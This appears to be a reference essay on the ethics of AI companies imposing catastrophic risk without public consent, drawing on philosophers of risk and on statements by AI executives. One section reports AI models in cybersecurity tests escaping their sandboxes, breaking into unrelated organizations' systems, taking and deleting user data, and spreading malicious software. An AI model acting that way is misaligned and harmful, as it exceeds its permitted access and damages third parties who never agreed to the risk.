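# Consent and democratic authorization for imposing AI risk on the public

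## What it means to impose AI risk without permission

Whether AI companies need the public's permission to build systems that could do great harm is a question in moral and political philosophy, and lately in politics too. It concerns frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Senior people at both say the technology could lead to a catastrophe, meaning mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Most of the people who would suffer in such a catastrophe have no part in deciding whether to risk it.

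### The terms

To impose a risk is to act in a way that raises other people's chance of being harmed, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children there, even if none of them is hurt. This definition doesn't settle whether the driver does wrong. A driver who keeps to the limit also imposes a risk, but it is much smaller and hardly anyone objects to it.

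Consent is a person's own permission, which makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, drilling a patient's tooth would be assault if the patient had not agreed to it. The patient can give this permission only for themselves, not for a stranger in the waiting room.

Authorization is permission that a body gives on behalf of a group it is entitled to decide for. When the elected board of an apartment building approves a new roof, a resident who voted against it still has to live with the scaffolding. Most people think the board's authorization is enough for a roof, even though she never consented.

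Legitimacy is a body's moral right to make a decision, whether or not the decision is good. If a soccer referee wrongly awards a penalty, the penalty still stands, and a spectator with a better view has no power to overturn it. Similarly, a legislature could have a right to decide about AI that a company lacks, even if the company would decide wisely and the legislature foolishly.

An act is permissible if it is morally allowed, all things considered. Someone who smashes a stranger's car window to free a child from the heat acts permissibly, even though the owner never agreed and no authority approved.

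The car window example shows that permission is not always necessary. Nor is it always sufficient. A passenger who knowingly gets into a car with a drunk driver has consented to the ride, but that consent does not make it acceptable to endanger pedestrians. Whether anyone needs permission to impose AI risk is therefore a separate question from whether permission from the right people would make the risk acceptable. Someone might hold that AI companies need the backing of a legislature, and also that no legislature could make a one-in-ten chance of extinction acceptable. Someone else might think a careful company needs no permission, but that clear public approval would be enough to make the risk acceptable. People who argue about AI often switch from one question to the other, for instance by listing the technology's benefits in response to the complaint that nobody agreed to the risk.

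### Who bears the risk and who decides

The people at risk differ in how much choice they have. Users have at least chosen the product and accepted some terms, though that may count for little. Non-users have not done even that, and they cannot protect themselves by avoiding AI, since a disease engineered with an AI system's help could also infect people who had never used a chatbot. People outside the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, do not vote for the politicians best placed to restrain those companies. Children cannot give informed consent, which requires a competent person who understands what is proposed and is free to refuse. Nobody can ask people who are not yet born for their consent, though a loss of control over AI would shape the world they live in or prevent them from ever existing.

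Far fewer people make the decisions. Executives and directors choose what to train and when to release it, investors supply the money, and governments decide whether to intervene. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The bills now before Congress have not yet changed that. Within a company, control can also rest with a few people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus as leaving the founders in charge more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the trust that helps govern the company.

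US rules require a company to disclose its risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's 335-page filing of October 2026 has 93 pages of them (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors who read this can decide not to buy shares, but people who own none bear the same risk to life without being offered a choice. Anthropic also told investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Compensation is the usual remedy for people who have borne a risk they did not choose, but after a large enough disaster there may be no one able to pay it.

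### What company leaders say about the size of the risk

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)." Amodei dislikes the term, but when pressed for a number at an event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has given figures of up to 20%. He expects AI to turn out well, but has also said he is reconciled to the possibility that it won't, and would at least like to be alive to see it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number and called himself an optimist, but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high." *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives ranges of 10% to 20% for Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei.

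These figures do not all measure the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. "Really, really badly" could mean any of these. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an essay attacking the companies, overstates Amodei's 25% by presenting it as the chance that the technology kills everyone.

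Evan Hubinger gave a more exact estimate in September 2026, putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The estimate followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a forecast made the same week by Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and then "most people could die."

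Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, distinguishes between kinds of risk. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would stop development and disappoint his investors if he had to. Three weeks later he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Altman had hacks, scams and misuse in mind and excluded a serious loss of control. Altman said that the world should accept these lesser harms, not that it has accepted them. His distinction also holds only if building the systems is not already a gamble with humanity, and Coxon and Hubinger say it is. A few days before the Shontell interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for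 a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026).

These risk estimates cannot be calculated from past AI catastrophes, because there is no record of any. Axios notes that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls every such figure a wild guess and thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Other critics suspect that companies talk about AI's terrible power because it raises their valuations and invites rules that favor the leading firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces a post Coxon wrote on leaving, which denied this and said that executives tone down their fears for the press. Mowshowitz likewise found that the danger is understated in the prospectus. The prospectus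 is weak evidence either way, since companies list remote risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The moral question remains even if the figures are quite doubtful. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1%, a tenth of the lowest figure that Musk, Amodei or Hubinger gives. With about 8 billion people alive, that is still 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). The builders' own beliefs also matter. A person who does something they think has a one-in-ten chance of killing a stranger deserves some blame, even if the real chance was one in a million. But if LeCun is right and the risk is small enough, AI belongs with cars and chemicals, and the case for asking everyone's permission is no stronger than it is for them.

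### Outsiders already exposed

Smaller harms have already reached people outside the companies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. A further search found a fourth incident, from January. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

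The affected organizations had nothing to do with the tests. One was a company with the same name as the fictional target. A model took user data from it in bulk and deleted records, so the harm also reached the company's users. Another model put harmful software on a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The model then got into the infrastructure of a security firm that owned one of those systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Anthropic reports no break-in at the rest, but the test still imposed a risk on them because it raised their chance of one. When Anthropic began notifying the victims, it could reach two of the first three, and neither had noticed anything.

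Anthropic at first described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. This is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, though METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, has had a similar accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests.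 In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and they are little evidence of how likely one is, but they help clarify the disagreement about permission. Nobody disputes that entering a company's systems without permission wrongs the company. People disagree about whether a developer also needs permission to run a test that might lead to such a break-in, when no one can tell beforehand whose systems would be affected. Requiring consent from everyone connected to the internet would make these tests impossible, and their purpose is to find dangers before a model's release. But if developers need no one's permission, they alone judge how much risk strangers should bear, and here the developer was wrong about its own precautions.

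### What the leaders say about their mandate

Both Altman and Amodei have said publicly that people like themselves should not make these decisions alone. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. *Sam Altman, then and now*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes him as explaining that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" His objection is an informal version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

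*Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a later interview in which Altman imagined delegates from major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that would set out what developers' AI systems may and may not do. Governments would represent the public under this scheme, whereas the 2016 plan would have let ordinary people elect a board concerned only with AI. That board was never created. Truthdig says Altman was lying, but its only evidence is that OpenAI's directors today are mostly current and former executives, which would also be true if he had meant the plan and later abandoned it.

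On the CBS program 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions about AI. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the exchange. According to CBS News, he also said in the interview, "I think it is an experiment," and described Anthropic as an attempt to put guardrails on it.

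Amodei concedes that no electorate chose the people in charge, but not that they are doing wrong. No one elects the head of a car company either, and people usually ask only that a carmaker obey laws made by someone with the right to make them. Amodei drew much the same conclusion and called for regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own. The companies' reason for carrying on in the meantime is that any company that stopped alone would fall behind the others. If that reason is good, it shows that they did not need permission, not that anyone gave it. The leaders themselves have acknowledged the campaigners'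 narrower point that nobody agreed to any of this.

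## The view that every exposed person must agree

The public's lack of consent to AI risk matters only if someone's consent was needed. On one view, everyone exposed to the risk had to agree, because people have a right not to be put in grave danger without their consent. A company that builds a technology it thinks might kill people would therefore wrong each of them, even if no harm results. The argument for this view starts from cases unrelated to AI.

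### Wronging someone without hurting them

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who walks into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her and plays a round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, the housemate doesn't wake, and the shooter never does it again. Philosophers call this a pure imposition of risk, because no harm comes of it. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the idea in her essay "Imposing Risks."

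Nearly everyone thinks the shooter has done something seriously wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses a similar case and points to signs that the shooter has infringed a right and not merely behaved badly. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, the sleeper or a passerby could rightly have used force to prevent it, and it would be fair to punish the shooter afterward even though nobody was harmed.

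It is harder to explain why the act infringes a right. One answer is that being at risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes an argument against this by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work will fall ill. Each man either has the traits that allow the toxin to make him sick or lacks them, and a man who lacks them has lost nothing. The 25% risk describes the group and our ignorance of who has the traits, not something each man has suffered. Bowen uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that risk is rarely or never harmful and the wrong done to the housemate must therefore lie elsewhere.

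John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy, and so needs a justification even if no harm results. He compares it to laying traps where she might walk, which takes away some of her safe paths whether or not she ever goes that way. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, objects that this is only a metaphor. The sleeping housemate has as many options in the morning as she had the night before.

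Thomson eventually denied that there is a right against risk, though Bowen notes that she saw its appeal. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson argues that people have a claim against others not to cause them harm, and that someone can infringe this claim without being at fault. She imagines a man who comes home at nine, as he always does, and turns on the hall light. Through a freak series of coincidences, this badly burns his neighbor. He couldn't have known, but he has infringed the neighbor's claim. If Thomson is right, an AI company that causes a catastrophe wrongs its victims however careful it was, while a company that takes the same risk and causes no harm has infringed no such claim. This is little help in deciding what companies may do now, and it doesn't explain how the roulette player wronged her housemate.

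Steigleder's own proposal is that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason. This gives the right answer in the roulette case, since fun is not a sufficient reason to endanger a life. But it requires good reasons rather than consent, and AI companies believe they have good reasons.

### Why good reasons might not be enough

The case for consent rests on Thomson's point that a person who consents to being harmed gives up their claim against that harm. MacLean (2012) holds in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent separates surgery from assault and a job from servitude. A surgeon's good reasons are not enough, because even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help must not perform it on a competent patient who has refused.

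Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, finds several faults with a rule that would let anyone violate another person's rights if they compensated the victim. Under such a rule, a company could impose risk on people without asking them, as long as it paid for any harm. One fault is that people would fear some violations even if they expected generous compensation. They wouldn't spend a month dreading the loss of a car they would be fully paid for, but they would be afraid of having an arm broken, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but never attacked. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and the attacker may be unable to pay. These last two faults are most serious in an AI catastrophe, because the dead can't be compensated and there might not be enough money to pay the survivors.

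Nozick does permit some acts that cross the boundaries of people's rights without their prior consent, when consent is impossible or very difficult to get and the benefits are great. AI companies could argue that they meet these conditions because they would have to ask eight billion people. But he excludes acts that people would fear even if they expected compensation, and a technology that might kill everyone seems as clear an example as any. He adds in a footnote that people may not fear a terrible outcome if its chance is small enough. His argument is therefore strongest against companies whose own leaders put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

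Nozick also considers paying everyone who bears a risk, whether or not they are harmed, as employers do when they offer higher wages for dangerous work. He expects such schemes to be enormously expensive to run. An AI company could in principle send a check to every person on Earth, but the check would not amount to consent, because recipients could not refuse the risk the way a worker can refuse a dangerous job.

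The closest case to AI in Nozick's chapter is a factory owner who wants to use an efficient but very risky process, which will be harmless if things go well. Nozick thinks the neighbors can stop him without owing him compensation. They would owe compensation to a person with epilepsy whom they barred from driving, because almost everyone drives and losing the right to do so is a hardship. Training a frontier model seems much more like the factory's unusual process than like driving. But Nozick concedes that a lot depends on how one describes an act, and an AI company could describe its work as writing software, which is a common activity.

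### What doctors have to obtain

The most developed rules about consent come from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her informed and voluntary consent, even if they all recommend it and other people would benefit. She can also change her mind after agreeing several times. People have repeatedly tried to apply these rules outside medicine. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines proposals to use them to legitimize the risks of new technology.

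AI developers don't know how likely a disaster is, but people may still be able to understand the risk well enough to consent to it. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) don't think uncertainty rules out consent to nanomaterials, engineered substances so small that scientists have trouble measuring exposure to them. Volunteers in drug trials agree to take substances whose effects nobody fully knows, and they need an open discussion of possible side effects and of what the researchers don't know. An AI company could similarly tell people that its staff disagree about the chance of extinction and have no way to calculate it. But a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should also make some effort to explain it again, and no one has done anything like this for the public. Medicine lets a proxy decide for patients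 who can't, but it's not clear who could be a proxy for people not yet born.

Consent must also be free of coercion and manipulation. AI companies don't force anyone to approve of them, but they know more about their systems than anyone else and profit from public approval. Spruit and colleagues note that even a doctor can steer a patient by the way she presents the options. The companies also argue that rivals will build the technology if they don't, which leaves the public to choose between one company's risk and another's. That alone doesn't make agreement invalid, since a cancer patient's consent to surgery counts even though all her options are bad. But unlike the surgeon, who didn't cause the cancer, the AI companies together create the danger that each cites as its reason to continue.

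Consent requires the option to refuse, and this is the requirement AI most clearly fails to meet. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, but someone who stops using AI is as likely as before to die in an AI catastrophe. Spruit and colleagues hold that no amount of reflection makes up for a lack of alternatives. They look for consent in individual dealings, as when a customer buys a product containing nanomaterials or an employee works with them, and accept that it suits collective exposure badly. AI companies have customers and employees too, but even if using a chatbot counted as agreeing to the risk, a customer could not consent on behalf of a neighbor who refuses. Nor could anyone withdraw consent, as patients can, once people had lost control of a superintelligent system.

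### The complaint against AI companies

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the best-known parts of this argument with a taxi ride. He asks readers to imagine riding with their two closest family members toward a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

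In August 2025, Häggström compared Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5 with the taxi driver's decision and listed three differences. The odds are known in the taxi but not for AI. AI could do much more good than saving five minutes, but everyone's lives are at stake. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. OpenAI released GPT-5, and no such disaster followed. On the view that risk alone can wrong people, this outcome doesn't excuse the company, just as the empty chamber doesn't excuse the roulette player, though it is some evidence that the danger from that model was small.

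The second difference is less favorable to Häggström than he suggests, because the example is persuasive partly due to its trivial benefit. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Jumping the bridge might now be reasonable, but the driver should still ask, because the lives are not his to gamble with and the passengers may see the matter differently. So the example supports a duty to ask even when the benefit is large, but it gives no guidance on what the driver should do if the passengers disagree.

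In the Truthdig essay, Émile Torres goes further and calls the companies' conduct tyranny because they are building an immensely powerful technology without the people's permission. Torres compares them to a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres argues that the authorities would surely rush to stop the company, and that a sane society would put AI executives on trial. The comparison is a fair challenge to executives who themselves give high odds of disaster, and it fits Smith's point that people may punish someone for a risk that never led to harm. Torres also imagines McDonald's announcing a 25% chance that its burgers will kill everyone who eats them in the next year. This comparison is weaker because people could avoid the risk by not eating the burgers.

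Torres complains that the companies never asked the public and that people would have said no. Torres wants the public to have a voice in the decision and predicts that they would vote to shut the whole project down. But if a majority voted for superintelligence, the companies could say that they had asked, and everyone who voted against it would still face a danger they had refused.

The 2026 campaign *Do not accept* presents the public's lack of consent as a mock contract. Its website lists what AI companies have "signed you up for," including that nobody understands how AI systems work and that the companies can't stop because someone else might get there first. The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each item. One item, that AI "will very likely kill everyone," is a stronger claim than the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers beside it supports. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending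 on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and a 10% chance is not "very likely."

Declining these terms doesn't remove the risk, so the slogan can only mean that people can organize and stop the companies. The campaign's main precedent is the Cold War, when rival governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons without asking each citizen to agree.

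### Eight billion vetoes

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk, thinks that requiring informed consent for a large project would let any affected person stop it, as if any passenger on a bus full of strangers could stop the driver. As Häggström reports the argument, giving every affected person a veto would amount to banning projects that affect many people. Anything less than a veto would not count as informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out."

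Arithmetic supports Hansson's view. If only one person in a million refused AI, there would be 8,000 refusals among eight billion people, and a single refusal prevents unanimity. If each person decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be a little over one in three in a town of one million, but about 1 in 10^3474 for the whole world ((1 − 1/1,000,000)^8,000,000,000). For an even chance of worldwide unanimity, the refusal rate would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion, but there are fewer people than that. Some of those refusing would have misunderstood the question, and others would be holding out for money.

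The comparison with medicine also fails here. A patient's veto covers her own body, and even then the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes an exception for refusals that put other people in severe danger. Patients have no general right to decide everything that affects their health. For example, someone who needs a new liver cannot insist on going to the front of the line. A veto over AI would stop it for everyone, including people who want it and who might die without a drug it could have helped discover.

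Hansson also objects that informed consent lets people accept or reject a plan somebody else has drawn up, but gives them no part in working out the alternatives. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed to the plan. A public that could only approve or block OpenAI's next model could not ask for a slower or narrower one.

A defender of consent could accept that one refusal should be enough. Perhaps a single person should be able to stop a project that might kill everyone, but it is much harder to accept the same veto over railways and vaccines. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that centralized decisions to impose risk need a justification and that the consent of those affected is the most promising one, more so than trying to determine how safe is safe enough. But he thinks actual consent is impossible to get from large numbers of people, and he turns to other kinds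 of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. Anyone who still insists on actual consent has to limit that requirement to the gravest risks.

### Where the right would begin

A right against any risk, however small, would forbid almost everything. Holm (2016) examines this difficulty in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Every driver raises the chance that some pedestrian will die, without asking pedestrians for their consent. In Smith's example, a man making toast runs a risk on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills his neighbor. If the neighbor has a right against even this risk, the man needs the neighbor's permission to make toast.

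The natural fix is to add a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Smith uses one in 500,000 as an illustration. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, more than 10%, is at least 50,000 times as high. If that estimate is even roughly right, AI companies can't defend themselves by comparing the risks they impose to those of toasters and cars.

But a probability threshold gives strange results in some cases. Smith imagines a man who takes 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, with a single bullet in one of them, picks one at random and fires it at a sleeping person. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which falls below the threshold, yet the act still seems outrageous. Smith also imagines a landowner who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the one neighbor who shares it, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million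 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes a right and dumping it in the river doesn't, even though the river is far more likely to carry harm to someone.

The river case matters for some of the lesser harms from AI. A test that might lead to a break-in at any of thousands of companies could leave each company's risk below the threshold. The case matters less for extinction, because each person's risk is as large as the overall risk. If there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, each person has a 1% chance of dying that way. The threshold therefore works best for the risk that most worries campaigners, but a developer could still keep each new model below it while the total risk from all models grew.

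Another option is to set the threshold by severity as well as probability. Nozick considers a rule on which an act violates someone's rights if p × h ≥ v, where p is the probability of harm, h measures how bad the harm would be, and v is a fixed value for all acts. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so v can be no higher than the certain loss of a penny. Suppose a life counts as $10 million and making toast has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. The expected harm is then one cent, so making toast would violate rights under the rule. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way to set v.

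Nozick thought that a theory might avoid this problem by relying on something other than probability. Smith tries this by asking how abnormal it would be for the harm to follow from the act. If the man with 100,000 revolvers shot the sleeper dead, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the revolvers. If the toaster burned down the house next door, people would want an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith concludes that people have a right against acts for which harm would be a fairly normal outcome, however improbable.

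Smith's test is attractive for AI because nobody can calculate the probabilities. If a company built superintelligence without a plan for aligning it (Hubinger says Anthropic has none yet) and lost control, hardly anyone would ask how that could have happened. But someone who expects AI to behave like ordinary software would say that a catastrophe could come only from a long chain of unusual failures. The test replaces a dispute about numbers with one about how the technology works, on which there is at least some evidence. It still needs a cutoff for what counts as abnormal enough, and Smith offers only a tentative suggestion about why people would have such a right.

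Steigleder compares what would happen if everyone could impose a kind of risk with what would happen if nobody could. A ban on driving or cooking would severely limit everyone's freedom, so people may generally do these things. With other risks, general permission would harm the people exposed too much, so anyone who wants to impose them needs a sufficient reason. Frontier AI fits the second group fairly well, since a ban would directly restrict only a few companies. But a company that could promise enough cures for disease might have a sufficient reason even without the consent of the people exposed.

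A reply that uses no threshold has the same problem. David McCarthy, whose work Smith discusses, holds that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a strong enough reason can outweigh the infringement. This permits driving, but it makes rights so weak that a desire for toast would be enough to override one. It also allows an AI company to impose risk without anyone's consent if the benefits are large enough. Holm considers a version in which those who infringe a right must pay compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both it and thresholds. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal unless someone can say what the right threshold is.

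Someone would also have to set the risk threshold. Nozick observed that a society might allow mining and trains because they are valuable, while banning a form of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to a passerby. He noted that without a central authority, nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone. If the companies set the threshold, they would be judging their own conduct. If each person set their own, the most cautious person on Earth would decide for everyone, which would restore the veto. That leaves a public body that can choose a figure and hold people to it whether or not they agree.

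### From everyone's consent to a majority's

Häggström himself concludes that the bioethicists' notion of informed consent is poorly suited to engineering projects that affect a whole society. But he argues that AI companies must still get the population's collective consent democratically. He thinks they would need it even if there were no catastrophe, because success would throw the labor market into chaos and transform every part of society. That consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met.

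Häggström turns to this kind of democratic consent, which is really authorization, because giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. That is a good reason to look for a substitute for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that a majority has the right to accept the risk for everyone. In his example of a car jumping a bridge, a majority doesn't seem to be enough. If two of the three passengers vote for the jump, the driver still shouldn't make it with the third in the car. The driver could let that passenger out first, but no one can exempt a voter who loses an election about AI from the risk.

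## Whether using AI, or having reason to agree, counts as consent

An AI company that cannot ask eight billion people for their consent might argue that they have already agreed in some other way. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises the same problem. One proposal is to spray sulfate particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody could opt out of the effects. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering research, scientists should "ideally obtain" the prior informed consent of the people affected.

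In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Explicit consent is what a patient gives a surgeon, and no one could collect it from the whole world. Implied consent is inferred from what people do, and hypothetical consent is what they would agree to under certain conditions. Some critics conclude that people did not consent to geoengineering because they could not decide on it directly. Wong objects that this follows only if explicit consent is the only kind. The same objection applies to Torres's complaint in Truthdig that AI companies never asked the public, since people may have given implied consent by using chatbots.

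One way to test these substitutes is to apply them to someone who has plainly refused. For example, a nurse may have read the company leaders' own estimates of the risk, used no AI products, and written to the companies to say she does not accept the danger. An argument that implies even she has consented is probably flawed.

### Living in a country

John Locke gave the classic argument for implied consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). To explain why people who had never sworn allegiance to a government must obey its laws, he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of its territory tacitly consents to obey it for as long as they do so. He counted owning land there, renting a room for a week, and even traveling on the highway. Some consent does work this way. A customer who orders a meal agrees to pay for it without saying so, because everyone knows what ordering means and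 she could have left.

David Hume replied in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that most people can't leave their country. A poor laborer who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. He stays aboard because he would drown if he jumped, and nobody would say he has freely accepted the captain's authority.

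The nurse has even less choice than Hume's laborer. If the laborer somehow saved enough to emigrate, he would at least escape his government, and Locke allowed people to end their tacit consent this way. The nurse could not escape a catastrophe that kills everyone by moving to another country. Locke's argument also shows at most that living in the United States is consent to the government's authority, not OpenAI's. A company could rely on that consent only if the government had made a decision about AI risk that the company could cite.

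### Using a chatbot

People who say the public has consented to AI usually mean that the public uses it. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million active users two months after its launch. In *Objection 1* (2024), part of a Vox article, the reporter Sigal Samuel calls this argument common but misleading. Consent normally means informed consent, and Samuel doubts that many users know, for example, that AI's energy demand has led Google and Microsoft to back away from their climate pledges. Many people also feel they have no choice. Samuel uses X only because it seems important for a journalist's job, and many young people in a survey felt pressure to use social media but wished it had never been invented.

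These two points don't apply to everyone. Plenty of people use chatbots because they like them, and some of the heaviest users work at AI companies and know the risks better than most critics. Pressure doesn't always cancel consent either, since people who take a job because they need the money have still agreed to do it.

A better reply, which Samuel also makes, is that agreeing to use a product is not agreeing to everything its maker does. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, notes that lending someone a car for an errand does not authorize every journey. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may have accepted the risk of getting a bad one. Even if she accepted every danger of the current model, she did not accept those of its successor, which may have abilities that no one could have described to her when she signed up.

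Samuel makes this point by contrasting "narrow" AI, which does a single task such as translation, with the attempt to build a general-purpose machine more capable than people. The contrast is too neat, because Samuel's examples of helpful narrow AI include editing text and writing code, which people now do with general-purpose models that companies are trying to make much more powerful. But the argument holds without a sharp line between two kinds of AI, because the next model may still be more dangerous than the one people chose.

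Some users know that their subscriptions help pay for the next model, and a defender could cite this as consent. Knowing this might make them partly responsible for the risk, but it doesn't mean they consented to it, just as someone who knowingly buys steel from a polluting mill has not agreed to breathe its smoke.

Some people's use of AI is no evidence that non-users consent to its risks. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, observes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms, which mostly protect the manufacturer, while nobody asks the pedestrians it might hit for their consent. Nearly everyone was in the pedestrian's position when ChatGPT reached 100 million users, about one in every 80 people alive.

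Some opponents of regulation prefer the market to politics without claiming that using AI counts as consent. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues for leaving most questions to families, churches, businesses and other private institutions, so that different people can reach different answers. That is a sensible way to decide whether children should use chatbots for homework, but it can't work for a risk of extinction, because if one group takes the risk, everyone else is exposed to it too.

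### Inferring consent from other risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, UCLA's dean of engineering, proposed a way to find out, without asking people, how much risk they accept. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk," published in *Science*, he assumed that society had already struck a tolerable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so the historical record would show how much risk a new technology could impose. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. Wong treats this reasoning as a form of implied consent, because it takes people's acceptance of one technology as acceptance of another that is about as risky.

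Starr compared activities by setting the number of deaths per person per hour of exposure against the average yearly benefit to each person involved. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* reports his best-known finding, that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones.

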